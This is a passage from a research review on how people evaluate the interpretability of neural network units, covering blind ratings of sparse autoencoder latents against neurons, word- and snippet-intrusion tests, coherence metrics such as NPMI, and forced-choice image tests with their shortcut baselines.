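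The blinding may also have been imperfect. A page full of DNA sequences almost certainly belongs to a latent, because DNA accounts for only a tiny fraction of the most similar neuron's activity. After rating a few dozen units, Jermyn could probably have guessed the type of many of the rest. This matters less if he guessed from how consistent the examples were, since that is roughly what he was supposed to rate. It would be worse if he recognised latents by something irrelevant, such as how often they fire, and then rated them more generously. Researchers could test for this by asking the rater to guess each unit's type and checking whether latents still score higher than neurons among the units guessed wrong.

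Readers can repeat the exercise because the team published the dashboards for both latents and neurons, with an option to sort them randomly. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whom the team invited to comment, trained a dictionary on a different one-layer model. He reported that the core results seemed to replicate and that a significant fraction of his latents were interpretable. But more than half of his latents belonged to a group that fired very rarely, and nearly all of that group detected the same direction, which he could not interpret. Jermyn's ratings left out latents that were dead or extremely rare, so his median describes a typical working latent rather than a typical dictionary entry.

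### Ratings by people outside the team

*Sparse Feature Circuits* avoids one of these problems because its raters were not its authors. Marks, Rager and colleagues used Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. They call their raters crowdworkers, which may give the wrong impression, because they recruited them from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI alignment and safety. They acknowledge that recruiting from this group influenced the results, and expect that a random sample of people would have disagreed more. They don't say how many raters took part.

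Each rater saw the tokens that activated a unit most strongly, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers switched the unit off, and passages with the activations shaded in blue. The rater then wrote a description and gave the unit two scores from 0 to 100, one for how interpretable it was and one for how complex its meaning was.

The researchers chose three groups of units. The first was chosen at random. The second was the 30 units with the largest estimated effect on a grammar task, in which the model must match a verb to a distant subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". The third was the 30 with the largest effect on a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. The researchers had deliberately trained this classifier on data in which the person's gender revealed their profession. The table gives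 the mean interpretability scores.

| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons | Latents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 | 20.2 |
| Largest effect on the grammar task | 30.2 | 62.3 | 32.1 |
| Largest effect on the biography classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 | 45.5 |

Latents scored higher than neurons in every row, and the gap for the biography classifier is more than twice the gap for random units. Choosing influential units instead of random ones raised the latents' mean by 9.5 points on the grammar task and 28.7 on the biographies. The neurons' mean changed little, falling by 2.4 points on the grammar task and rising by 3.4 on the biographies. The researchers picked latents and neurons in the same way, so the large gaps don't come from comparing hand-picked latents with random neurons.

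We would roughly expect this if neurons mix several concepts. A neuron can have a large effect on the biography classifier because one of its meanings is relevant, but a rater still sees all the others. One neuron with a large effect on this task seems to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, but more strongly to any token in a sentence that contains capital letters or numbers. The researchers could not tell whether it would contribute more to detecting gender or profession.

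The influential latents may have scored well because the task was easy to understand. Many of them detect gendered pronouns or names, and another fires on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). Nearly anyone could describe these. Latents for the grammar task were probably harder for these raters to interpret, because the raters often noticed the topic of a text and overlooked its grammar. The scores therefore don't show whether the influential latents scored well because they matter to the model or because they represent simple concepts.

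The right row to quote depends on the question. Researchers trying to explain a classifier's behavior will look at the latents with the largest effects, so 81.5 is the relevant score, at least for tasks this simple. The random units are the fair test of whether dictionaries in general are easier to understand than neurons. There the gap is 20 points, and the average latent scores only 52.8 out of 100. This result is much less favorable than a median of 12 out of 14, although the two scales differ too much for a direct comparison.

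### What counted as a neuron

The neurons in the 2024 comparison may also have been an unusually weak baseline, because Marks, Rager and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of the model's activations. That includes coordinates of the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Elhage and colleagues explain that in the middle of some layers, the network applies a function to each coordinate separately, which encourages concepts to line up with individual coordinates. The residual stream has no such step. We could rotate all of its coordinates together and adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no particular reason for any one coordinate to mean anything.

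Bricken and colleagues compared their latents with neurons of the first kind, which could have been interpretable but mostly weren't. This makes their comparison the more demanding one, even though it had only one rater.

The broader definition could also have revealed which units were neurons, because some of the coordinates it counts as neurons take negative values and latents never do. One of the researchers' example neurons is positive on tokens that start with a capital letter and negative on many others. They don't mention hiding the type of unit from the raters, who were researchers interested in AI safety and may well have heard that latents were supposed to be clearer. Calling these ratings independent is safer than calling them blind.

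### Attention latents under a strict standard

The ratings in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* cover more models but include no neurons. The dictionaries come from attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Two authors together inspected 30 random live latents from each dictionary. They set what they called a relatively high bar. For example, a latent would pass if they noticed a clear pattern in all 20 of its strongest examples and throughout a random sample of weaker ones.

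Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, 80% of latents passed on average. The share was 83% for a dictionary from a two-layer model and 66% for one from Google's Gemma 2B. Within GPT-2 Small, the share ranged from 97% in three of the first five layers to 60% in the ninth.

With only 30 latents per dictionary, most of these differences could be luck. The 95% confidence interval is 41% to 77% for the ninth layer and 47% to 83% for Gemma 2B. The first layer's interval starts at 82%, so the drop from the first layer to the ninth is probably real. The authors found mostly syntactic latents in the early layers, such as those for single tokens or token pairs, and more complex concepts in the middle layers. Raters may have found the early layers easier because the patterns there are simpler. The authors also warn that they may have missed abstract latents that are hard to spot on a dashboard, which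 would lower the later layers' scores.

These percentages support the claim that most attention latents have a recognisable pattern more strongly than the claim that latents are easier to interpret than neurons. The pass rate is higher than in the 2022 ratings, where only about 35% of ordinary neurons passed an easier test, as we would expect if latents really are clearer. But the two studies had different raters, models and kinds of layer, and the 2022 raters had a two-minute time limit. The attention raters also knew that everything they looked at was a latent from their own dictionaries, and because they worked together, we can't tell how often they would have disagreed.

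### Since 2024

Researchers seem to have done few blind ratings of latents against neurons in newer language models. Interpretability studies still use people, but often for tasks with a right answer, such as the intruder test that Paulo and Belrose used. For vision-language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that SAEs make individual units significantly more monosemantic, and bases its benchmark on a large user study. It also finds that sparsity and dictionary size influenced the result most.

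For language models, the direct human comparisons still come mainly from a one-layer model and a six-layer model. The 2026 results that make neurons look better don't contradict these comparisons, because they mostly concern other properties, such as how few neurons it takes to control a behaviour. The most closely related 2026 result, by Shabalin and Piotrowski, supports the reasoning behind the 2023 design, since neurons fell behind latents only when the examples included weaker ones. A new blind rating that used only the strongest examples could easily find no gap.

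## Can people spot the example that does not belong?

Two raters can see the same pattern in a latent and still score it differently because one is stricter. An intruder test avoids this problem by asking the judge to find the example that doesn't belong, a question with a right answer. Researchers used the test on topic models and word embeddings for years before anyone tried it on latents, and they discovered much of what can go wrong with it in that earlier work.

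### Word intrusion in topic models

A topic model finds themes in a collection of documents without labels. It describes each topic as a set of probabilities over words, and each document as a mixture of topics. In one model of *New York Times* articles, for example, the most probable words of one topic include "play", "film", "movie" and "theater". Researchers used to evaluate these models mainly by held-out likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts documents it wasn't trained on. Like reconstruction error for dictionaries, held-out likelihood doesn't measure whether a person can make sense of what the model learned.

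Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) measured this directly in *Reading Tea Leaves* with a word-intrusion task. A person sees six words in random order and tries to pick the one that does not belong. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, has a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another. If it did not also have to be probable in another topic, it would often be a rare word, and people could find it for that reason alone. Most people will pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess when the words are "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire".

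A topic's score, which the team calls model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder:

$$\mathrm{MP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}(i_s = \omega)$$

Here *S* is the number of people, *i*ₛ is the word that person *s* picked, and ω is the true intruder. The term inside the sum is 1 if the person picked the intruder and 0 otherwise. One of the clearest topics in the study had the five words "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". Suppose the intruder is "garage", and seven of eight people pick it while the eighth picks "museum". The model precision is then 7/8, or 0.875. People guessing at random would average 1/6, or about 0.17.

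One of the worst topics had the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of eight people again chose the same word as the intruder, but it was "taxis", which the model had put in the topic. At most one person can have found the real intruder, so the topic scored at most 0.125. It seems fair to mark the topic down for containing "taxis", but the other four words make a recognisable politics topic, and the score doesn't distinguish it from a topic that is pure noise.

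### Good predictions, unclear topics

The second task, topic intrusion, tests whether the model assigns topics to documents sensibly. A person reads the title and first few sentences of a document and sees four topics, each as a list of eight words. Three of these have the largest shares of the document according to the model, and the intruder has a small share. The score, topic log odds, takes into account how bad a wrong answer is:

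$$\mathrm{TLO} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\log\theta_{\text{intruder}} - \log\theta_{\text{chosen by }s}\right)$$

where θ is a topic's share of the document. A correct answer contributes 0. If the intruder's share is 1% and someone picks a topic with a share of 20%, that answer contributes ln(0.01/0.20), or about −3. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well because it has one obvious subject. The article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce, was near the bottom.

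Chang and colleagues ran both tasks on three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, trained on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. Eight paid workers answered each question. The correlated topic model generally predicted unseen documents best but got the worst scores from people. Across all the models, model precision tended to be lower when likelihood was higher.

The correlated topic model looks for topics that tend to occur together. The team suggests that this may have lowered its score, because an intruder could come from a topic closely related to the one shown. Its questions would then be harder even if its topics were just as clear. The study is therefore stronger evidence that likelihood can't replace human judgments than that the best-predicting models have less clear topics.

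The workers had instructions to judge the words by meaning, not by grammar or spelling. This suits topic models but wouldn't suit dictionaries, because many latents respond to grammar or to particular strings of letters, and a judge who followed that instruction would find them meaningless.

### Replacing the judges with a formula

Once the field had a human test, researchers looked for a cheap calculation that would give the same results. The one that became standard is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance:

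$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i,w_j)}$$

A program estimates the probabilities by scanning a large reference collection, such as Wikipedia, through a window a few words wide. Suppose "museum" and "gallery" each appear in one window in 1,000, and both appear in one window in 10,000. If they were unrelated, they would share only one window in a million, so they occur together 100 times as often as expected by chance. In base-10 logarithms, the top of the fraction is 2 and the bottom is 4, giving an NPMI of 0.5. Unrelated words get 0, and words that always appear together get 1. A topic's coherence score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

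The denominator corrects a bias towards rare words. *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) gives the example of two topics to which human raters gave full marks: "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor" and "album, band, music, release, song". Without the correction, they scored 0.61 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, apparently because the words in the second topic are much more common. With it, they scored 0.59 and 0.56.

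Lau and colleagues also automated the intruder test. They trained a ranking program to pick the intruder using several measures of how strongly each word is associated with the others. The training needed no human answers, because the researchers already knew which word was the intruder. When they averaged over all the topics in a model and took word counts from the same kind of text, the correlation between the program's results and people's was 0.83 to 0.95. For single topics, it was only 0.55 to 0.65. People weren't perfectly consistent on single topics either, and the scores from two random halves of the judges correlated at about 0.75.

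People's scores on the intruder test and their direct ratings of coherence correlated at 0.9 or slightly higher for whole models, but at about 0.65 for single topics. Only a quarter of people found the intruder in "business, company, corporation, cluster, loch, shareholder", because "loch" distracted them, although raters thought the topic was very coherent. Everyone found the intruder in "choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist", but raters thought that topic was close to meaningless. Averaging over a hundred topics partly cancels errors like these. An intruder test should therefore be better at comparing dictionaries than at comparing single latents, though the correlations for whole models come from only nine models per collection.

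### Coherence scores found winners that people did not

After 2014, developers of topic models largely stopped asking people to judge the topics. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues reviewed forty papers on neural topic models, which use neural networks to learn topics, in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021). All forty papers reported more coherent topics, but none included a systematic human evaluation. Lau and colleagues had validated NPMI only on older models, and the newer models' scores were well above the range in which anyone had checked it.

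The team trained one classical model and two neural ones on the same texts and showed each topic to at least fifteen people. They had calculated that the 2009 study's eight judges per topic were too few. On NPMI, a neural model called D-VAE scored clearly highest and the classical model clearly second. People's judgments didn't confirm this ranking. D-VAE did somewhat better than the classical model on word intrusion but worse on ratings, and the differences were small. For every model, an average of between 70% and 80% of people found the intruder.

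Hoyle and colleagues estimated how often NPMI would mislead a developer. They repeatedly drew two sets of fifty topics, treated them as rival models, and checked whether their NPMI scores and human scores differed significantly. Between 31% and 48% of the significant differences in NPMI had no counterpart in the human scores. Even for the best automatic measure they tried, the figure was about a fifth.

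Part of the explanation is that NPMI tends to be higher for obscure topics. D-VAE's topic "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae" has an NPMI of 0.46, while the classical model's "album, band, music, song, released" has 0.29. Words like "basidia" rarely appear outside articles about fungi, so they almost always appear together. People said they knew the words in over 90% of cases for the classical model but only 70% for D-VAE. When the team dropped answers from people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose substantially, but NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

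The intruder test could give a good topic a low score. One topic, made up of "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "kitchen", "broker" and similar words, described the newspaper's property listings well. Only 23% of people found the intruder, though, because "taxes" doesn't obviously go with "bedroom" unless you know that the newspaper prints those listings.

### Sparse word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a list of a few hundred numbers, and the positions in this list can be hard to interpret, just as neurons can. In the widely used GloVe embedding, one of the positions with the largest values for "mathematics" also has large values for "kashmir", "algorithms" and "heat". Researchers tried to fix this by rewriting embeddings so that each word uses only a few positions, and they borrowed the word intrusion test to check whether it worked. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell did this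 in 2012 with an embedding of sparse, non-negative numbers.

In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) used sparse coding, an older method related to the sparse autoencoder. Three judges saw a position's four top words and an intruder. The intruder came from the bottom half of that position's list but the top tenth of another's. The judges' average agreement rose from 57% on the original embeddings to 71% on the sparse ones.

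Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings, expanding 300 positions into 1,000, which makes their study a direct precursor of intruder tests on dictionaries. They used the same kind of intruder as Faruqui and colleagues and tested 300 positions of each embedding. Three paid workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. Guessing would find 20% of the intruders.

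| Starting embedding | Version | Intruders found | All three workers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Original | 23% | 22% |
| GloVe | Sparse coding | 28% | 21% |
| GloVe | SPINE | 68% | 47% |
| word2vec | Original | 26% | 18% |
| word2vec | Sparse coding | 42% | 28% |
| word2vec | SPINE | 75% | 48% |

With 300 questions, guessing has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so the result for the original GloVe embedding is indistinguishable from chance. But the workers weren't choosing at random, because all three agreed 22% of the time, and three people guessing among five words would all agree only 4% of the time. They must often have agreed on a word that wasn't the intruder, as people did with "taxis", so agreement between judges isn't enough to show that a unit has a meaning.

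SPINE's lead over sparse coding is very large, but the comparison wasn't quite even. Subramanian and colleagues tuned their autoencoder to maximise an automatic coherence score from Lau and colleagues, which measures something close to what the test does, but they ran sparse coding on its authors' recommended settings.

Another study suggests that the rival method can do much better. In *Word Equations* (2020), a sparse-coding baseline named after Faruqui scored 77% on a five-word intruder test, compared with 28% and 42% in the SPINE study. This test picked the intruder at random from the bottom half of the list and took its candidate words from a filtered list of common ones. The underlying embeddings may have differed too. Whatever the cause, a gap this large means that intruder scores are only comparable within the same test.

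### Four activating examples and an intruder

Paulo and Belrose adapted the test to latents by replacing words with snippets of text. They wanted judges to see each latent's tokens in context, partly because many latents are active on several tokens in a snippet. Their dictionaries came from four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Each dictionary had about 32,000 latents, of which 32 were active at a time.

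To build a question, they sort a latent's activating examples by strength, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles), and draw four examples from one decile. The intruder is a snippet that activates some other latent but not this one. All five snippets are 32 tokens long. In the four genuine examples, highlighting shows which tokens activate the latent. The intruder has no such tokens, so the program highlights random ones, matching the average number highlighted in the genuine examples, rounded down. The judge has to pick the intruder, and random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

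The two researchers were the human judges and answered about 10 to 20 questions per latent. The latents and deciles were in random order so that the judges would rarely see the same latent several times in a row. They didn't know which decile a question came from.

The published version of Paulo and Belrose's paper covers 105 latents and reports a mean human accuracy of 64%, close to the 65% that an early version reported for 56 latents. In the top deciles, the mean is 78%. Accuracy was over 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for only one in seven. Some correct answers will have been lucky guesses. If a judge either recognises the intruder or guesses at random among all five examples, an accuracy of 64% means that the judges recognised it in 55% of questions, because 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.64.

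Deciles avoid the weakness of the equal intervals used in the 2023 blind ratings, so an average over them describes the latent's typical behaviour. Accuracy was lower on weaker activations, falling by up to 20 points from the top decile to the bottom, but it remained well above chance. For the clearest latents, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the weakest decile.

The study shows that people can recognise what most of these latents respond to, but it doesn't include neurons, so it can't show that people would do worse on neurons.

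### What fifteen questions can show

The score of a single latent is much less certain than the average. If a judge's true accuracy on a latent is *p* and the judge answers *n* independent questions, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{15}} \approx 0.12$$

An observed score of 65% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from about 41% to 89%. If two latents score 65% and 80%, the one with the lower score could easily have the higher true accuracy. A judge would have to answer about 90 questions per latent to reduce the standard error to 5 points.

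Cut-offs have the same problem. If a latent means nothing to the judge and every answer is a guess, the judge still has about a one in six chance of getting at least five of the fifteen questions right, which gives the latent a score above 30%. Spreading fifteen questions over ten deciles also leaves only one or two questions per decile for each latent, so the results by decile are meaningful only when pooled over many latents.

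The mean of 64% doesn't have this weakness. If the 105 latents are a fair sample, its standard error is under 5 points however widely the scores vary. That error accounts only for chance in which latents were sampled, not for how the two judges might differ from other people.

### People and language models on the same questions

Paulo and Belrose also gave the test to language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 50 questions for each latent, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores (0.85 in the early version). This is about as high as could be expected, given the noise in the human scores. If the latents' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 25 points, a model that imitated the human judge perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.9.

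Three other large models agreed fairly well with people (correlations of 0.76 to 0.80). The small Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of only 0.52 and found just 27% of the intruders. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger, so 0.83 shouldn't be treated as a ceiling for language models.

Claude scored lower than people on most latents. Paulo and Belrose consider this good news, because it suggests that the model isn't finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. The gap also means that a model's accuracy can't be used to estimate human accuracy. People may well find a latent fairly easy even if the model scores 50% on it.

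To see whether people agree with each other, both researchers judged a smaller set of 40 latents, and their scores correlated at 0.87. This is surprisingly high, because each latent had only three to five questions. With four questions and an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is 24 points, so scores from separate sets of questions would differ a lot by chance. The paper doesn't specify whether both people saw the same questions, but the correlation suggests that they did. If so, the two colleagues found the same questions hard, but a new set of questions might rank the latents differently. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one of the two people and 0.69 with the other.

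### Scoring without a judge

Running a large language model on every latent is still expensive, so Paulo and Belrose tried a cheaper method called example-embedding scoring. It borrows its design from forced-choice tests with images. A small model converts each snippet into an embedding, and similar snippets should get similar embeddings. If a latent has a clear meaning, a new activating snippet, *q*₊, should be closer to the latent's other activating examples than to non-activating ones:

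$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i \cos(q_+, e_i^+) - \sum_i \cos(q_+, e_i^-)\right)$$

The *e*⁺ are embeddings of activating examples, the *e*⁻ are embeddings of non-activating ones, and the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are. If the new snippet's average similarity is 0.62 to the activating examples and 0.48 to the non-activating ones, Δ₊ is 0.14. The method makes the opposite comparison for a new non-activating snippet, then combines the results into a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

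In the early version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose found that example-embedding scores correlated at only 0.48 with human intruder scores. They suspected that an ordinary embedding model doesn't take highlighting into account, so it compares whole snippets rather than the particular tokens on which the latent is active. For the published version, they trained a model with 400 million parameters on sets of highlighted examples, and the correlation rose to 0.78. Without this training, the same model reached 0.42.

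The training examples came from about 300 latents of another dictionary, all of which had scored above 0.7 on both detection and fuzzing, which rely on explanations. This may be why the new scores agree even more closely with fuzzing (0.87) than with people. The method does not use explanations to score a latent, but they influenced which examples it was trained on. The study tested agreement with people only on the SmolLM2 latents. For the dictionaries of two other models, it compared the scores only with other automatic scores.

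### What makes an intruder too easy

A high intruder score is less informative when the intruders are easy to spot. Paulo and Belrose draw theirs from snippets that activate any other latent. Most of these will be about a different subject, so a judge can often identify the intruder by subject alone. A dictionary of broad, vague latents could therefore outscore one whose latents make fine distinctions that judges miss. Taking intruders from closely related latents would make the test harder, but an intruder that is too closely related can seem to belong, as with Chang and colleagues' correlated topics. Lau and colleagues found similar cases, such as a topic about composers and opera whose randomly chosen intruder was "singer".

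A good score is weak evidence that a latent is monosemantic, because intruders can also be easy to find when the latent has more than one meaning. For example, a latent might fire equally often on recipes and on Korean text, and the judge might recognise both. With probability 1/8, all four genuine examples have the same meaning, and the intruder is obvious. With probability 3/8, there are two of each, and the intruder is the only snippet without a partner. With probability 1/2, there are three of one kind and one of the other, and the judge has to guess between two odd ones out. The expected accuracy is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 75%, which is higher than the average latent scored. With three equally common meanings, it would still be 56%.

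The highlighting may also reveal the answer. A latent that fires on a phrase produces an unbroken run of highlighted tokens, whereas random highlights are usually scattered. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) studied this kind of clue in fuzzing, where non-activating examples also carry artificial highlights. On 500 GPT-2 latents, a rule that labelled an example "active" whenever its highlights formed a single run was right 92% of the time, averaged over active and inactive examples, and 91% on another 500. The rule used neither the explanation nor the text, while language models given both were right 84% of the time. On a small set of Gemma latents, the rule did worse than the language models.

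Judges don't necessarily use every clue available to them. When Chen rearranged the highlights so that they no longer revealed anything, the accuracy of the only original scoring model available for retesting barely changed. Nobody seems to have run the same check on people or on intruder tests, and a person who has answered hundreds of questions may well learn to recognize random highlighting. Paulo and Belrose's design already matches the number of highlights, and it could also match their arrangement by copying the positions from one of the latent's real activating examples onto the intruder.

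## Can people predict what a latent in an image model responds to?

People can usually predict which of two new images will activate a latent strongly. In the largest study comparing latents with neurons, people were correct more often for latents, by 4 to 9 percentage points. But people can also beat chance on this test without understanding the latent at all, and researchers have measured how much this inflates the scores.

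### Two panels and a choice

The test was first used to study neurons. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues applied it to Inception v1, the model with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations...* (2020). Each neuron is one channel, a filter that the network applies at every position in the image, and its activation is the average over those positions. On one side of the screen, a participant sees nine images that activate the neuron strongly, and on the other side, nine that activate it least. Between them are two new photographs, one from each extreme, and the participant picks the one that they think activates the neuron strongly. A random guess is right 50% of the time.

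Borowski and colleagues found that ordinary photographs explain a neuron better than synthetic images, which a program adjusts until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. Participants were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Only 10 people took part, but a second experiment with 23 people gave 91% and 72%. Specialists in this kind of network did no better than lay people.

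Two remarks in the paper look important in hindsight. Three participants said that the weakly activating images had been important to their decisions. The researchers also admitted that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and didn't know how the participants had done it.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to 767 units in nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every model, and units in larger or newer models were no easier to interpret than those in Inception v1.

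The 80% accuracy applies only to images from the two ends of the activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues took the new images from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, accuracy fell sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th. Units that people found easy to predict at the extremes were not always easy to predict at these lower percentiles.

### Latents against neurons

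Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison of latents and neurons in image models in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, revised in 2026. They recruited 481 people online for three experiments, and 392 completed them successfully. The models were ResNet50 and VGG16, two older networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each participant saw only neurons or only latents and answered 40 questions, each about a different unit.

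The latents did not come from a sparse autoencoder. The team used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), an older method that approximates a table of activations *A* as a product of two smaller tables:

$$A \approx Z D^{\top}, \qquad Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0$$

Each row of *A* is the layer's activation on one image. The columns of *D* are the directions, and *Z* holds the amount of each direction in each image. Because no entry can be negative, NMF can only build an activation by adding directions, which tends to leave many amounts at or near zero.

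For each of 80 neurons per model, the team found the 300 images that activated it most and used NMF to extract ten directions from its whole layer's activations on those images. They paired the neuron with the direction, or latent, that was most often the strongest of the ten. They also compared how much the neurons and their paired latents mattered to the model's output. There was no significant difference in ResNet50, and the latents mattered slightly more in VGG16.

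| Experiment | Model | Weakly activating images | Latents | Neurons | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | Any subject | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 |
| II | ResNet50 | Similar subjects to the strong ones | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 |
| III | VGG16 | Similar subjects to the strong ones | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 |

All three gaps are statistically significant. In the first experiment, participants scored 78.8% on neurons, close to the 83% that Zimmermann and colleagues found for the same network, so the new participants don't seem unusual.

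This is good evidence that a clearer direction usually exists somewhere near a given neuron, but it is weaker evidence about the typical latent in a large dictionary. Colin and colleagues did not pick one of the ten directions at random because it might have captured only noise. That is reasonable for a fair comparison with each neuron, but anyone rating a whole dictionary has to include the noisy latents. NMF also compresses the layer's many neurons into ten directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder usually expands the layer into thousands of latents. The team preferred NMF because it is more stable to train and because its directions, like the activations in these layers, are never negative. They suggest future research on dictionaries learned from a layer's full activations.

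### "Not a monkey"

A flaw in the first experiment led to the second. In one of the neuron questions, the weakly activating images show monkeys, and so does one of the two new photographs. A participant can rule out the monkey photograph and pick the other one without knowing what the nine strongly activating images have in common.

To make this harder, Colin and colleagues looked up the category labels of the strongly activating images and searched for weakly activating images with the same labels, such as dogs to match dogs. When there weren't enough matches, they moved up a hierarchy of word meanings to a broader category, in up to four rounds. This worked for all but one unit, which they dropped.

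The gap in accuracy between latents and neurons nearly doubled with the control. It should have shrunk if people had been doing well on latents only by ruling out subjects. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on neurons and rose by 1.6 on latents, but different people took part in the two experiments, so changes this small could be partly due to chance. After looking through the questions, the researchers judged that the control had only partly solved the problem.

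### Deeper layers, and which network is clearer

Accuracy on latents rose with layer depth, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of latents grows with depth. That would make sense if deeper layers pack in more concepts, but it is less certain than the advantage itself. With about 80 units per network, the difference between 0.38 and 0.24 in VGG16 could easily be due to chance. The difference between 0.35 and 0.09 in ResNet50 also falls just short of the usual standard for significance, according to a rough calculation that treats the two sets of units as independent.

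The two networks also change places depending on what people look at. On neurons, ResNet50 and VGG16 scored 76.2% and 77.1%, which is effectively a tie. On latents, ResNet50 was ahead, with 85.1% to 81.5%. The proposed explanation is that ResNet50 has more superposition, so looking at its neurons one at a time hides more of what it represents. To check this, the team measured how concentrated each latent's direction **d** is on a few of the layer's *p* neurons:

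$$H = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert \mathbf{d}\rVert_1 / \lVert \mathbf{d}\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p}-1}$$

The first norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values, and the second is the direction's ordinary length. With four neurons, a direction scores 1 if it uses only one of them, about 0.59 if it uses two equally, and 0 if it uses all four equally. The average score was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, so ResNet50's latents are spread over more neurons, as the explanation predicts. But the difference is small, and it comes from only two networks, which differ in many other ways.

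### A score of 60% for knowing almost nothing

Most of the same researchers later measured how well participants can do by ruling things out. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues repeated the forced-choice test on two of Zimmermann and colleagues' models, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the neuron's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images give almost no information about what the neuron responds to. Participants still saw the panel of weakly activating images and chose between two photographs.

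People should have scored 50%, which is chance, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 over 2,480 trials and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, over 1,840 trials. Both results are significantly above chance.

Borowski and colleagues had included a condition with no reference images, in which people scored close to 50%. This condition didn't reveal the problem because it also removed the weakly activating images, which people use to rule out an answer. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. The two controls give quite different values for accuracy without the explanation, so the measured usefulness depends on which images the control removes.

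The published scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. The reversal is fragile, however. Sampling error in the two baselines alone is about 3 points either way, nearly as large as ViT-B/32's new lead. Subtraction isn't the only possible correction, either. If people rule things out when they can and otherwise need to understand the neuron, a better measure is the share of the remaining questions they got right:

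$$\frac{83-60}{100-60} \approx 0.58 \qquad\qquad \frac{80-53.6}{100-53.6} \approx 0.57$$

The two networks do equally well on this measure. The control is therefore convincing evidence that the original ranking was unreliable, but it doesn't establish the reverse ranking.

The shortcut may also affect the comparison of latents with neurons. Matching the subjects of the images should have reduced it in the second and third experiments, but what remained could be larger or smaller for latents than for neurons. Running the control with uninformative images on both would test whether it differs.

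### Pointing and naming

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaces the forced choice with two tests that have no wrong answer to rule out. Both begin with the same display for a latent: nine photographs that activate it strongly, a heatmap for each showing where in the photograph it fires, and one synthetic image. (The way of generating the synthetic image matters. In a blinded pilot on 100 random latents, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that four people and two language models all rated a newer method's images as clearer than those from MACO, the method used here.)

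In the localizability test, the participant sees a new photograph and clicks where they think the latent fires. The score depends on how hot the heatmap is at that point. Let *p* be the share of the photograph's pixels that are cooler than the clicked one, and *p*_μ the share that are cooler than the heatmap's average. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[8pt]0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

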